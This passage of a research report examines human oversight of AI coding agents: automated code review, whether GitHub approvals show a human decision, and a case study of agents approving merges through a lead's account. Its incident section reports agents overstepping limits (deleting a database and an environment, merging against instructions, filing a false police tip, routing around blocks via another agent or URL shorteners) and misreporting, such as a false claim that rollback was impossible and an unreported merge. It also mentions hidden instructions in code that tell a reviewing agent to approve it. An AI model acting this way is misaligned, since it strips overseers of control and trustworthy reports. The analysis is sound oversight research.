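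Incidents at Honeycomb also rose, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, roughly in proportion to the number of changes. We can't tell from these counts whether people were reading less carefully, because more changes would bring more incidents even if reviews stayed as thorough.

### The case for automated reviewers

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. He says agents can now find defects, enforce coding standards and explain changes to the team more cheaply and quickly than people can. He considers it a dead end to have agents write code that people must review, because people can't keep up and their approvals become a formality that gives false assurance.

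The queue model supports Monperrus's point about keeping up. He is also right that traditional review was never very good at finding deep bugs, as Bacchelli and Bird found. His claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code has weaker support, since the source he cites dates from 2015. Much of his evidence for agents' ability comes from a test of whether they can fix reported problems, rather than whether they can judge somebody else's fix.

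He acknowledges that a reviewing agent may miss flaws that the writing agent introduced, so he recommends several independent reviewers and specialized ones for security. He concedes that nobody has a complete defense against instructions hidden in the code that tell a reviewing agent to approve it. He would also keep people involved in high-risk changes and in those "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to".

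The most favorable company data comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which introduced a product that uses several agents to look for bugs in a pull request and then check one another's findings. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Reviews took about 20 minutes on average. In one case, the system found that a routine-looking one-line change would have broken a service's login process, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed.

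Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, adds in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This figure is more informative than the count of comments because the checks in place at the time had missed every one of those bugs, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement.

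The figure may also be somewhat too high. Anthropic's reviewing agents can draw on information about past incidents, and Clinton doesn't say whether the company withheld it for this test. An agent that had read about a failure would find its cause more easily. Even if the figure is right, the agents would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the product's findings as incorrect. But people often ignore automated comments without marking them. In the projects studied by Zhong and colleagues, at least 85% of the conversations that a reviewing agent started ended with its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggested edits, compared with 56.5% of people's. The data ends in November 2025, and newer agents may do better.

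*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that 45% of those reviewed only by software were eventually merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. This doesn't show that the software reviewed them badly, because people may have ignored changes they never wanted, leaving software as the only reviewer.

According to Clinton, people at Anthropic still review regulated and critical code, and check a sample of the changes that agents approve. This arrangement is closer to the one Monperrus proposes than his title suggests. Both depend on somebody recognizing in advance which changes need human review, and a small reduction in payment retries might not look like one of them.

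### Whether a reviewing agent can know what people meant

A reviewing agent could probably find that fewer retries would make more checkouts fail, or that a test for double charges was missing. It would need information from outside the code to know that the change should wait until after Thursday.

Most reviewers, human or automated, begin with the changed lines, the repository and the description. If the coding agent misunderstood the chat thread, its description will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who compares the code with that description will find that they match.

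*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tests how well automated review tools raise the concerns that human reviewers raise. The researchers reconstructed 446 pull requests that changed instruction files for coding agents. They gave three commercial or open-source tools the repository, title and description, and two human judges checked which of the original reviewers' concerns each tool had raised. The tools missed concerns that the human reviewers had raised. Instruction files are an unusual kind of code, so the results might differ for payments code.

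Giving the reviewing agent the Slack thread would help. Clinton recommends connecting security agents to chat threads and earlier reviews because they need context from outside the code. In the payments example, an automated reviewer with access to the thread could have more context than the human reviewer. It could detect the words "but not before Thursday's release" and hold the change back.

A reviewing agent might misread a request in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose each agent misunderstands ten requests in every hundred. If their errors are unrelated, about one misunderstanding per hundred requests would get past both. If the two agents run on the same model and read the same messages, the number could be close to ten. In the data collected by Zhong and colleagues, the agent was reviewing its own work in 94% of the conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written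 code.

A different model would reduce this risk, but the thread still wouldn't show what the Thursday limit covers. To review the payments change usefully, an automated reviewer would need to find the engineer who mentioned Thursday, ask what the date covered, and leave the pull request unapproved until the engineer replied. Agents rarely asked about constraints in the experiments on vague requests described earlier, and over 95% of the AI review comments that Zhong and colleagues examined dealt with defects or improvements to the code.

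## Can the record show that a person approved a change?

An approval on a pull request records the account that submitted it, the time, and the version of the code it covered. It doesn't show whether the engineer who owns the account submitted it or a coding agent did, using the account with the engineer's permission. If payments started failing on Friday and someone found an approval from an engineer's account, they would probably take it as proof that an engineer had looked at the change, even though an agent may have submitted it.

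### Who merges agents' work

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) sorted 29,585 pull requests from public GitHub projects by who started them and who merged them. The pull requests involved GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and coding tools from OpenAI. The researchers treated the account that made the first commit (a saved set of edits) as the one that started the work. They counted an account as an agent if GitHub labeled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "devin", and counted all other accounts as people.

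Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People's accounts did almost all the merging regardless of who started the work, and automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged.

Even for these 54 cases, we can't tell how often agents made the decision. In 33 of them, a person had finished a review before the automated account merged the change, so the software was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Someone may have told GitHub to merge anything that passed its tests, or an agent may have acted on its own authority, and the logs look the same in both cases. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided on alone, and suspect the true number is lower.

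That limit holds only if agents use accounts that are recognizable as agents'. The researchers compared their sorting with GitHub's labels and found an error rate of 0.36%, but those labels also describe accounts, so an agent logged in as a person would have passed the check as a person. OpenAI's tools and Claude Code may have worked under their users' names more often than other tools did, which may partly explain why people seemed to start nearly all the work done with them.

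The data is also old, with over 90% of the pull requests dating from April to September 2025. Clinton has since written that Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of the company's code, while engineers keep "final approval". If so, Anthropic's merge log often lists an agent that was carrying out an engineer's decision.

Other studies suggest that the choice of account affects what happens to a change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitting account also merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. This may limit independent oversight, as the paper warns, but the same account could appear twice either because an agent did both steps or because a developer read the agent's work carefully and then merged it.

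*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five projects in which almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. Pull requests approved by someone other than the author were merged at about the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without that approval, 12% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's, mostly because people merged their own. In one project, a deletion was merged under a human author but stalled for lack of approval when a bot account proposed it. Having a separate account seems to have made it harder for the agent to get changes merged without approval, and an agent that uses its user's account could avoid that restriction.

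### A team with two sets of records

A researcher can't tell from GitHub's records alone how often agents act through people's accounts. For *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) had transcripts of the agents' sessions. He is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyzes confidential financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outside auditors examine how a business protects its customers' data. It planned to offer GitHub approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change.

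The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, all under his GitHub login. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged the results. The engineers' agents likewise used the engineers' accounts.

The team merged 786 pull requests in the twelve weeks to October 16, 2026, and Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as coauthor. The other 428 came from his account without a marker, and he counted them because agent sessions opened nearly all his pull requests. The transcripts supported this assumption in 330 of the 342 cases he could check. A bot that updates outside software opened 63 of the remaining 129. The other 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker, and some of those may also be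 agents' work.

For approvals and merges, he searched the transcripts for commands that sessions had issued and matched them to GitHub events. When he checked 30 of these matches by hand, 29 were right. The transcripts came only from his own machine, and because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, they went back only to September 14. They include the weeks when the team worked under its approval rule, but they don't record what the engineers' agents did.

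### How the study tested each merge

From October 3, GitHub enforced two conditions on the main branch, the shared version of the code. Every change needed an approval from an account other than the author's, and it had to pass a required check. Manji then used GitHub's records to test independently whether each merge had met them. A merge passed if both of these statements were true:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that went in, and that approval still stood.
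- The latest run of the required check on that same version had started, finished and passed before the merge.

The exact version matters because an agent can keep editing after a review. Suppose a reviewer approves cutting payment retries from five to two, and the agent then cuts them to one in response to another comment. If the rule accepted an approval of any version, the record would appear to show that the reviewer had approved the cut to one, which they never saw. The order of events matters too, since a test that passes after the merge can't have stopped a fault from being merged.

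The results below exclude the updates from the bot.

| Period | Merges | Passed the test |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| July 21 to September 27, before the rule bound everyone | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| September 28 to October 2, with lapses in enforcement | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From October 3, into the main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |

In the first period, the automated checks had passed in time for 379 of the 391 merges, but most merges had no approval from a second account. In the second period, enforcement lapsed several times, mostly during urgent security work. Of the 18 merges that failed the test, 14 were approved afterwards and four never were. The company's change log listed four merges as having passed their checks, although three had failed them and the fourth had not been checked in time.

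Agent sessions had made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. They could do so because they shared his login, which had administrator rights. An agent with those rights could in principle produce an approval itself, and could also change the settings so that no approval was needed.

The perfect score after October 3 is partly expected, because GitHub was enforcing the same two conditions. A second test is still useful because it can find merges where GitHub didn't enforce them. On October 14, for example, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Six had changed since an engineer approved them, and the required check hadn't run on the new versions. All six later passed the check, and the combined change received a new approval before it joined the main branch. GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to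 Manji.

For the 263 merges into the main branch, the test proves that the code had passed its required check and that a second account had approved that code. It can't show who was using the second account.

### The 71 approvals

Manji then combined the two sets of records to see where the approvals had come from.

| Approval that the merge relied on | Pull request came from | Merges |
| :-- | :-- | --: |
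| An engineer's account | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, marked as agent work | 57 |
| The lead's account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, unmarked | 14 |

The last two rows total 71 merges, or 27% of all merges, whose only approvals were submitted by agent sessions through Manji's account. An agent had also worked on the code in 57 of them. GitHub's record still shows two named people, an engineer who proposed the change and a technical lead who approved it.

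The team intended its agents to work this way, and nobody had forged anything. The reviewing session examined each pull request and checked its tests before approving it. Some approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and others were decisions he had left to the session. He didn't record which were which, so even he can no longer tell them apart.

Nobody can establish who decided to approve the 71 changes, so they can't be counted as changes that no person considered. By October 16, 43 of them were running in the live product. Manji expects an auditor to attribute those approvals to him, but no auditor has examined them yet.

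The merges are just as hard to interpret. From September 28, his account carried out 317 of the team's 332 merges, excluding the bot's updates. He found that for all but seven of the 317, an agent had issued the command, run a script that merged the change, or set it to merge automatically. Chung and Hassan's method would presumably have counted all 317 as merges by a person. Their finding that people's accounts do the merging can therefore be accurate without showing how much of it people do themselves.

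Knowing who submitted an approval wouldn't establish whether a person had reviewed the change. An engineer might study a change for an hour, decide to accept it, and have an agent submit the approval. Another might click "approve" without reading anything. The first change had more human oversight, although an agent submitted the approval.

### What the engineers meant by an approval

The other 192 merges relied on the engineers' accounts, but those approvals were not necessarily purely human. When Manji surveyed both engineers, one explained that review agents "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review" (the diff is the set of changed lines). The engineer then reads the findings and the draft, checks whether they are valid, and decides whether to post the review.

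This engineer answered 3 out of 5 when asked whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' work, and the other engineer answered 4. The engineer who answered 3 wrote, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

If that account is accurate, a person made a decision each time, whereas the record doesn't show this for the 71. A person who checks an agent's findings may not discover what the agent missed, but the engineers also looked beyond the findings. The first ran a test five times on their own machine and saw it fail three times, even though the automated checks had passed. The second said that review helped when they tried a change against something outside the diff, such as extreme values, and added little when they just read the changed lines "like a model would".

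Whether a reviewer read every line is therefore a poor measure of review. Someone who skims the payments change but tries it with a slow payment provider may learn more than someone who studies both changed lines. GitHub would record the same approval for each.

The number of approvals is no better as a measure, because some approvals involve no new judgment. GitHub canceled an approval whenever the code changed after it. This kept each approval tied to the right version, but reviewers then had to approve again. From September 28, there were 106 cancellations on 84 pull requests, and in 29 of them the only change was that the branch had taken in the latest shared code. The first engineer called approving again "close to zero effort" when the proposed lines hadn't changed.

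In the most worrying case for the payments channel, the reviewer had thought carefully. Just after the study period ended, the first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", which was a fix for a figure that could pass as valid when it wasn't. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer later proposed the fix separately for one of them.

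A reviewer could easily do the same with the retry setting by approving it and adding "but wait until after Thursday". The merge rule would count the approval and ignore the comment. Anyone who read the comment would see the engineer's decision to wait, but the approval that controls merging would contradict it.

### Limits that existed only in writing

An agent can also act against its instructions, and an account record doesn't show when it has. On August 19, a session at Bashi AI merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, although it was supposed only to research and report. The session's report didn't mention this, and the team found out from a routine query. GitHub would have shown the merges under the account the session was using. Enforcement on the main branch would now stop such a session from merging unapproved code there, but the session could still merge a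 change that someone had approved, even against its instructions.

When sessions made mistakes, the team wrote standing corrections into files for later sessions to read. Manji reviewed 45 corrections from September 21 to October 8. A technical control fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were text only, and they would reach a later session only if someone gave it the file. These counts are approximate because a model helped sort the corrections and no second person checked the results. The study doesn't report how often agents broke the 35 written rules.

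Anthropic makes a similar distinction for work that people assign in Slack. Its *How GitHub prompts work* describes a file of standing instructions in a repository as "guidance rather than a gate". For approvals, the difference between guidance and a gate affects the evidence as well as the agent's behavior. If an engineer tells a session, "Don't approve anything until I've seen it," the approval on GitHub would look the same whether or not the session waited.

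### Approvals under an agent's own name

A team can avoid some of this confusion by letting an agent approve changes openly. GitHub's Copilot can do this if an administrator allows it, and GitHub cancels its approval if the code later changes, as it would a person's. Even where Copilot can't approve changes, each of its reviews now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready, but that opinion doesn't count toward the required approvals.

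In November, GitHub added labels that let other software identify Copilot's reviews and comments (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). A company could use them to count the merges that relied on Copilot alone. Manji had to search the transcripts of about 2,200 sessions to get the equivalent count for Bashi AI.

Openly letting software approve code changes is becoming more common. PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning toolkit, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The system is modeled on one at Meta that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language-model review.

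Clinton reports that Intercom, which makes customer service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is encouraging, although Clinton doesn't say how much of the improvement came from automatic approval. Anthropic logs the signals and reasoning behind every automated approval, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

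These approvals aren't presented as human approval, and they don't show that a person accepted the change. A team that can see which changes only software has approved can decide whether that is good enough for, say, a payment setting. At Bashi AI, nothing in GitHub's records gave anyone a reason to ask whether software approval was enough.

Using software approvals openly doesn't prevent hidden ones. A company could turn off Copilot's approvals and believe that people approve everything, while some engineers have their personal agents submit reviews for them.

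### When the work starts in Slack

The Bashi AI study covers one company, one repository and three people, with only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers he surveyed, and chose which incidents to record. He also used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. We can therefore infer little about other companies from the 27% figure. The sessions began from written briefs, not chat messages, so the study can't show whether assigning work in chat makes such approvals more or less common.

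If an agent can use a person's account, nobody can tell from a GitHub approval alone whether the person or the agent decided. This should also be true of work assigned through chat, because GitHub stores the same details about an approval however the work began.

With Claude Tag, a pull request from the payments channel would at least show that software had prepared it, and Anthropic's link back to the Slack thread would lead to the request. But the reviewer uses a separate account, and if the reviewer has a personal agent that submits approvals under their name, the pull request will attribute the code to an agent and the approval to a person, even though the personal agent may have approved the change.

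Chat may also preserve decisions better than the Bashi AI team did. Suppose the second engineer writes in the thread, "Fine by me once Thursday's release is out." Slack records the name, the time and the condition, but not which version of the code the engineer had in mind, and the agent may change the code later. GitHub's approval records the version but not the person who decided, so an investigator would need both records and some way to connect them. The message is also weaker evidence if an agent can post from the engineer's Slack account. Manji makes the same point about any record of a decision that an agent could have written.

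Transcripts may also be easier to find. In the Slack app that Claude Tag replaced, Anthropic made session records visible to the whole organization on business plans, so an investigator didn't need access to one engineer's laptop. Those records still wouldn't show what a reviewer read on GitHub.

People can now approve changes in chat. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sends a reviewer a direct message in Slack with the name of the person asking, the pull request, CodeRabbit's summary of it, and an "Approve" button. If a person presses the button, a human action is behind the approval, which nobody can establish for Bashi AI's 71. But the reviewer of the payments change could press it after reading one sentence about retries. On Friday, the pull request would presumably show the same approval as if the reviewer had spent an hour testing the checkout.

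## What do reported incidents show about how oversight fails?

Most of the incidents below began with someone instructing an agent directly or with an automated process, and none began like the payments request, with an employee tagging a coding agent in a thread. They still show what happened at real companies when agents did things that nobody had approved, how long people took to notice, and what kept the damage small. Companies and journalists often leave out how the agent got its task, and they sometimes disagree about whether the agent was at fault.

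### A request from one agent to another

In the closest case, from Anthropic, a Claude agent starts investigating without waiting for a person when an alert reports a fault in the company's live systems. Clinton writes that the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, drafts an account of what went wrong, and sometimes writes code to fix the problem. Its only permissions are to create documents, read the logs, and post in company channels. Deploying a fix takes a separate agent and a human reviewer.

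After Anthropic upgraded the model, this agent used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do so. People caught the attempt during review, and Clinton says the review step worked as designed.

The agent doesn't seem to have broken any technical limit. Permission to post in a Slack channel is harmless if only people act on the posts, but when coding agents take requests from Slack, anything that can post there can request code. Each agent's permissions looked sensible separately, and the problem appeared only when one agent could write to the other. Clinton says he learned this the hard way, and he now counts access to other agents as part of what an agent can do.

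The upgrade matters too, because the agent's behavior changed while its permissions apparently stayed the same. A company that had watched the older model for months might reasonably have concluded that the agent would never ask another agent for help, and the upgrade would have made that conclusion out of date. Clinton advises limiting access and actions rather than relying on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do.

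The request also came from an alert rather than a person, so a reviewer who wanted to know why the change was needed could have asked only an agent. In the payments channel, a reviewer could at least ask a product manager, though the product manager might not know much about retries.

Clinton has first-hand knowledge of the incident, and his company had no obvious reason to invent it. But he covers it in one paragraph of an article about how well Anthropic's security works, and Anthropic sells the agents. He doesn't say when it happened, what the reviewer saw, or whether the coding agent had already written anything. The fix may have been good, so the case is evidence that an agent can find a way around a limit, but not that it would have damaged anything.

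It's also unclear how general the protection was. Anthropic doesn't have people review all of its code, so a person might not see a similar request about a less critical system before release. Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other. Clinton writes that they now do so routinely on Slack, in the same channels people use, and that the company logs every message between agents and raises alerts when one misbehaves.

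In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, describes what could happen without a review step. Hochstein expects some companies to let agents repair live systems unaided, and expects the agents to succeed most of the time. In this forecast, the agents eventually meet a fault they can't handle and make it worse by trying to fix it. People arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, possibly while the agents are still trying. Hochstein has no example of this yet, but the forecast explains why it was valuable that Anthropic's review step involved a person before the first repair.

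### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees could access company and user data that they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

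According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen the agent's answer, although it isn't clear whether the engineer meant to post it afterwards. So the agent got both the content and the destination wrong. People who ask an agent a question in a shared space rarely say where the answer should go, since a colleague would usually know.

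Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent only answered a question. Clayton said that a note in the footer identified the agent as automated, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew this. According to Clayton, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton also said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

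Clayton is right that a person made the harmful change and that a person could have posted the same bad advice. But the agent removed a check by posting without approval. The engineer who had asked for the analysis might have tested it, or at least hesitated, before passing it on. We can't know whether that would have helped.

Having a person between the agent and the live system did not prevent the incident at Meta. That person knew that the advice came from software and used it anyway. The advice was also posted where other employees could have corrected it, but this didn't prevent the incident either. One employee asked the question, an engineer ran the agent, and the agent posted the answer, but in its statement, Meta holds the person who acted last responsible. In the payments channel, that would probably be whoever merged the change.

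### What Kiro deleted at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon published a rebuttal, saying that the incident affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon attributes the incident to a "misconfigured role", meaning incorrectly set permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted, so it leaves the figure of 13 hours unaddressed.

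The two sides disagree more about how to describe the incident than about what happened. According to coverage summarized in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but it was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If this is right, the agent chose a destructive action and the access settings allowed it to take effect.

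Amazon is probably right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't tell us whether one would have. Most people would hesitate before deleting part of a live service, so permissions that are safe for them may be unsafe for an agent that doesn't hesitate. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* also quotes Amazon as saying it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one incident can't show whether they are.

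Outsiders can verify little about the incident. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released its internal report and that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. The available accounts don't show what the engineers asked Kiro to do, whether they typed it into a terminal or a chat window, or whether anyone was watching. Amazon, which blames user error, afterwards required peer review for access to live systems. That is a sensible remedy for user error, and it would also have added a second person to check the agent.

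### A review rule that Amazon denies

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's shopping business had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including about six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a run of incidents. The note also listed new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times reported that someone later deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the note.

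The same newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a version of that story, attributes this to a note from Treadwell, the executive who called the meeting. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI.

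Amazon may have dropped the rule after Treadwell proposed it, or the note may have described one group's practice. Either way, Amazon isn't a sound example of a company that now requires senior approval for AI-assisted code. The only change it has confirmed is the peer review that followed the Kiro incident. The retail outages also show little about oversight of agents. Amazon attributed the six-hour failure to a faulty software deployment, and the published reports don't establish that an agent was involved.

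### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days in July 2025 building a web app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing it. The app used a live database of business contacts. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes press coverage, says he came back to find that the agent had erased the database.

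The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, wouldn't work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had to rely on the agent that caused the damage to learn how bad it was, and someone more trusting might have given up on data that still existed. A requester who reads only an agent's summary in a chat thread depends on the agent in much the same way.

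Replit didn't dispute the main facts. In a post reproduced by NDTV, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from those that real users depend on. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which people can plan with the agent without risking live code. These changes suggest that a "freeze" had previously been only an instruction to the agent, not a technical restriction.

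Of these incidents, Replit's gives the best reason not to blame chat too quickly. Lemkin was the requester, the owner and the person watching. Nobody else gave the agent instructions, and the limit was clear. Lemkin also had warnings, since Tom's Hardware describes earlier complaints about unrequested changes and made-up data, although he was still fairly positive about the product at the end of the eighth day. Having a single attentive owner doesn't help much if the agent can delete the database while that owner is away.

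The freeze also resembles the second engineer's "not before Thursday's release", since both are limits on timing that exist only in words. The engineer's limit is weaker because it was a remark to colleagues and covered only one of the two fixes. But the case is a poor guide to how often an agent would ignore a freeze today, because Replit's agent was built on models from mid-2025 and current models are much better at following instructions over long tasks.

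### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude filled in the form as a witness who remembered "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

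Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, states that the test's rules barred Claude from buying anything, giving out personal data, opening or using accounts, or making destructive submissions. The rules "did not rule out form submissions". The rule writers probably had in mind forms that delete or break something, but a false witness statement damages a police investigation without deleting anything. This is the clearest example among the incidents of an instruction that left a gap, and it resembles the vague constraints that agents handled badly in experiments by Huang and colleagues.

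Nobody noticed at the time. A full record of the session existed, but nobody had a reason to open it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery to September 28, 72 days after the tip. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), the company began reviewing its test records in July but started with cybersecurity tests and widened the search only later.

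The harm stayed small because the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it to investigators. This was lucky, since neither Anthropic nor the police had designed the spam filter to catch an AI agent inventing evidence.

Philadelphia police called Anthropic's two-month delay in reporting the tip unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Both views are reasonable, because the tip did little damage but a ten-week delay would have been serious if an investigator had believed it.

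In other cases Anthropic found, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and accessed data that the site's owner had put behind a fee or an access token. It also used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. This last case is much like the Slack request, because in both Anthropic had blocked one route and Claude found another that the limit didn't cover.

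Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It says the new tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but expected, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed, or how often the behavior occurred, so we can't tell whether the false tip was one failure in a hundred tests or one in a million.

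### Why the public record is misleading

These incidents can show how oversight fails but not how often, because they are public only because something went wrong and somebody talked about it. If reviewers stop 99 bad changes out of 100, outsiders will probably hear only about the one they missed. In Clinton's story, unusually, people caught the problem, and it became public only because the company chose to tell it.

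Most reports also omit how people assigned the work. Clinton mentions Slack because the message was the point of the story. A journalist covering an outage has less reason to ask whether an engineer used a ticket, a terminal or a chat thread. The absence of chat from an account is therefore only weak evidence that chat wasn't involved. Harmful changes that began in a chat thread may already have been reported publicly without any mention of chat.

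Reports of an incident can change its details as they spread. NDTV wrote that Replit's agent had deleted a "code base", but the post from Masad that it reproduced refers to data from a database. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The AI-written summary in its entry on Meta, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), attributes the exposure to the agent and omits the employee who acted on the agent's advice. The monitor's explanation also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but OpenClaw is a separate open-source product to which Clayton had compared Meta's agent. Anyone using such entries to count incidents would record this one as an agent acting alone.

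People also have reasons to blame AI or to clear it. "Rogue AI" makes a better headline than "wrong permissions", while a company that sells a coding agent would rather blame its users. Amazon makes Kiro, so it has an incentive to insist that the cause was user error, though it could still be correct.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 leaders at large American and British companies. The figure is weak evidence of how often these tools cause incidents, because Undo has a commercial interest in the result and "linked to" could cover almost any connection.

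The 81% figure would be hard to interpret even from a neutral source. Suppose AI helps write half of a company's changes, and those changes cause incidents as often as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. So the 81% could arise even if AI-assisted code were no worse than other code. To compare them, we would need the failure rate of each kind of change, which the survey doesn't provide.

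Undo's respondents also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before their teams fully understand it. This is more relevant to oversight, but it is managers' estimate of what their engineers understand, with no equivalent figure for code written by people.

### How the incidents compare

In all five incidents that clearly involved an agent, the agent had the access it needed, and the safeguard that failed was an instruction, a custom or an assumption. The same was true of the research session at Bashi AI that merged changes against its instructions. This pattern has the most support in the public record, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent receives work through chat.

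The incidents offer less support for the other worries about the payments channel. Vague wording clearly contributed to the false tip and perhaps to the incident at Meta, but by Lemkin's account the instruction to Replit's agent was plain. None of the reports describes a team that failed to act because each member expected someone else to. That is weak evidence against the bystander effect, since accounts of outages seldom mention people who saw something and didn't respond.

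| | Anthropic's Slack request | Meta's forum answer | AWS and Kiro | Replit's deletion | False police tip |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| **Did it involve workplace chat?** | Yes, between two agents | No, but it involved an internal forum | Not reported | No | No |
| **How did the work reach the agent?** | An automatic alert | An engineer asked it to analyze a colleague's question | Engineers let it make changes | One user instructed it directly | An automated test |
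| **What was unclear?** | Whether it could ask another agent to act | Where the answer should go | Not reported | Little, by the user's account | Whether it could submit forms |
| **Who answered for the outcome?** | Not reported | The employee who followed the advice, according to Meta | The user, according to Amazon | Replit accepted the blame | Anthropic |
| **When did a person first look?** | At the review step | Before acting on the advice | Not reported | After the deletion | 72 days later |
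| **What limited the harm?** | Human review | Meta ended the exposure within two hours | It affected one service in one region | The data was recoverable | The police system flagged it as spam |
| **What does the company say?** | Review worked as designed | The employee should have checked | Wrong permissions, not AI | It should never have been possible | The impact was minimal |

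## Which safeguards restore oversight, and what do they cost?

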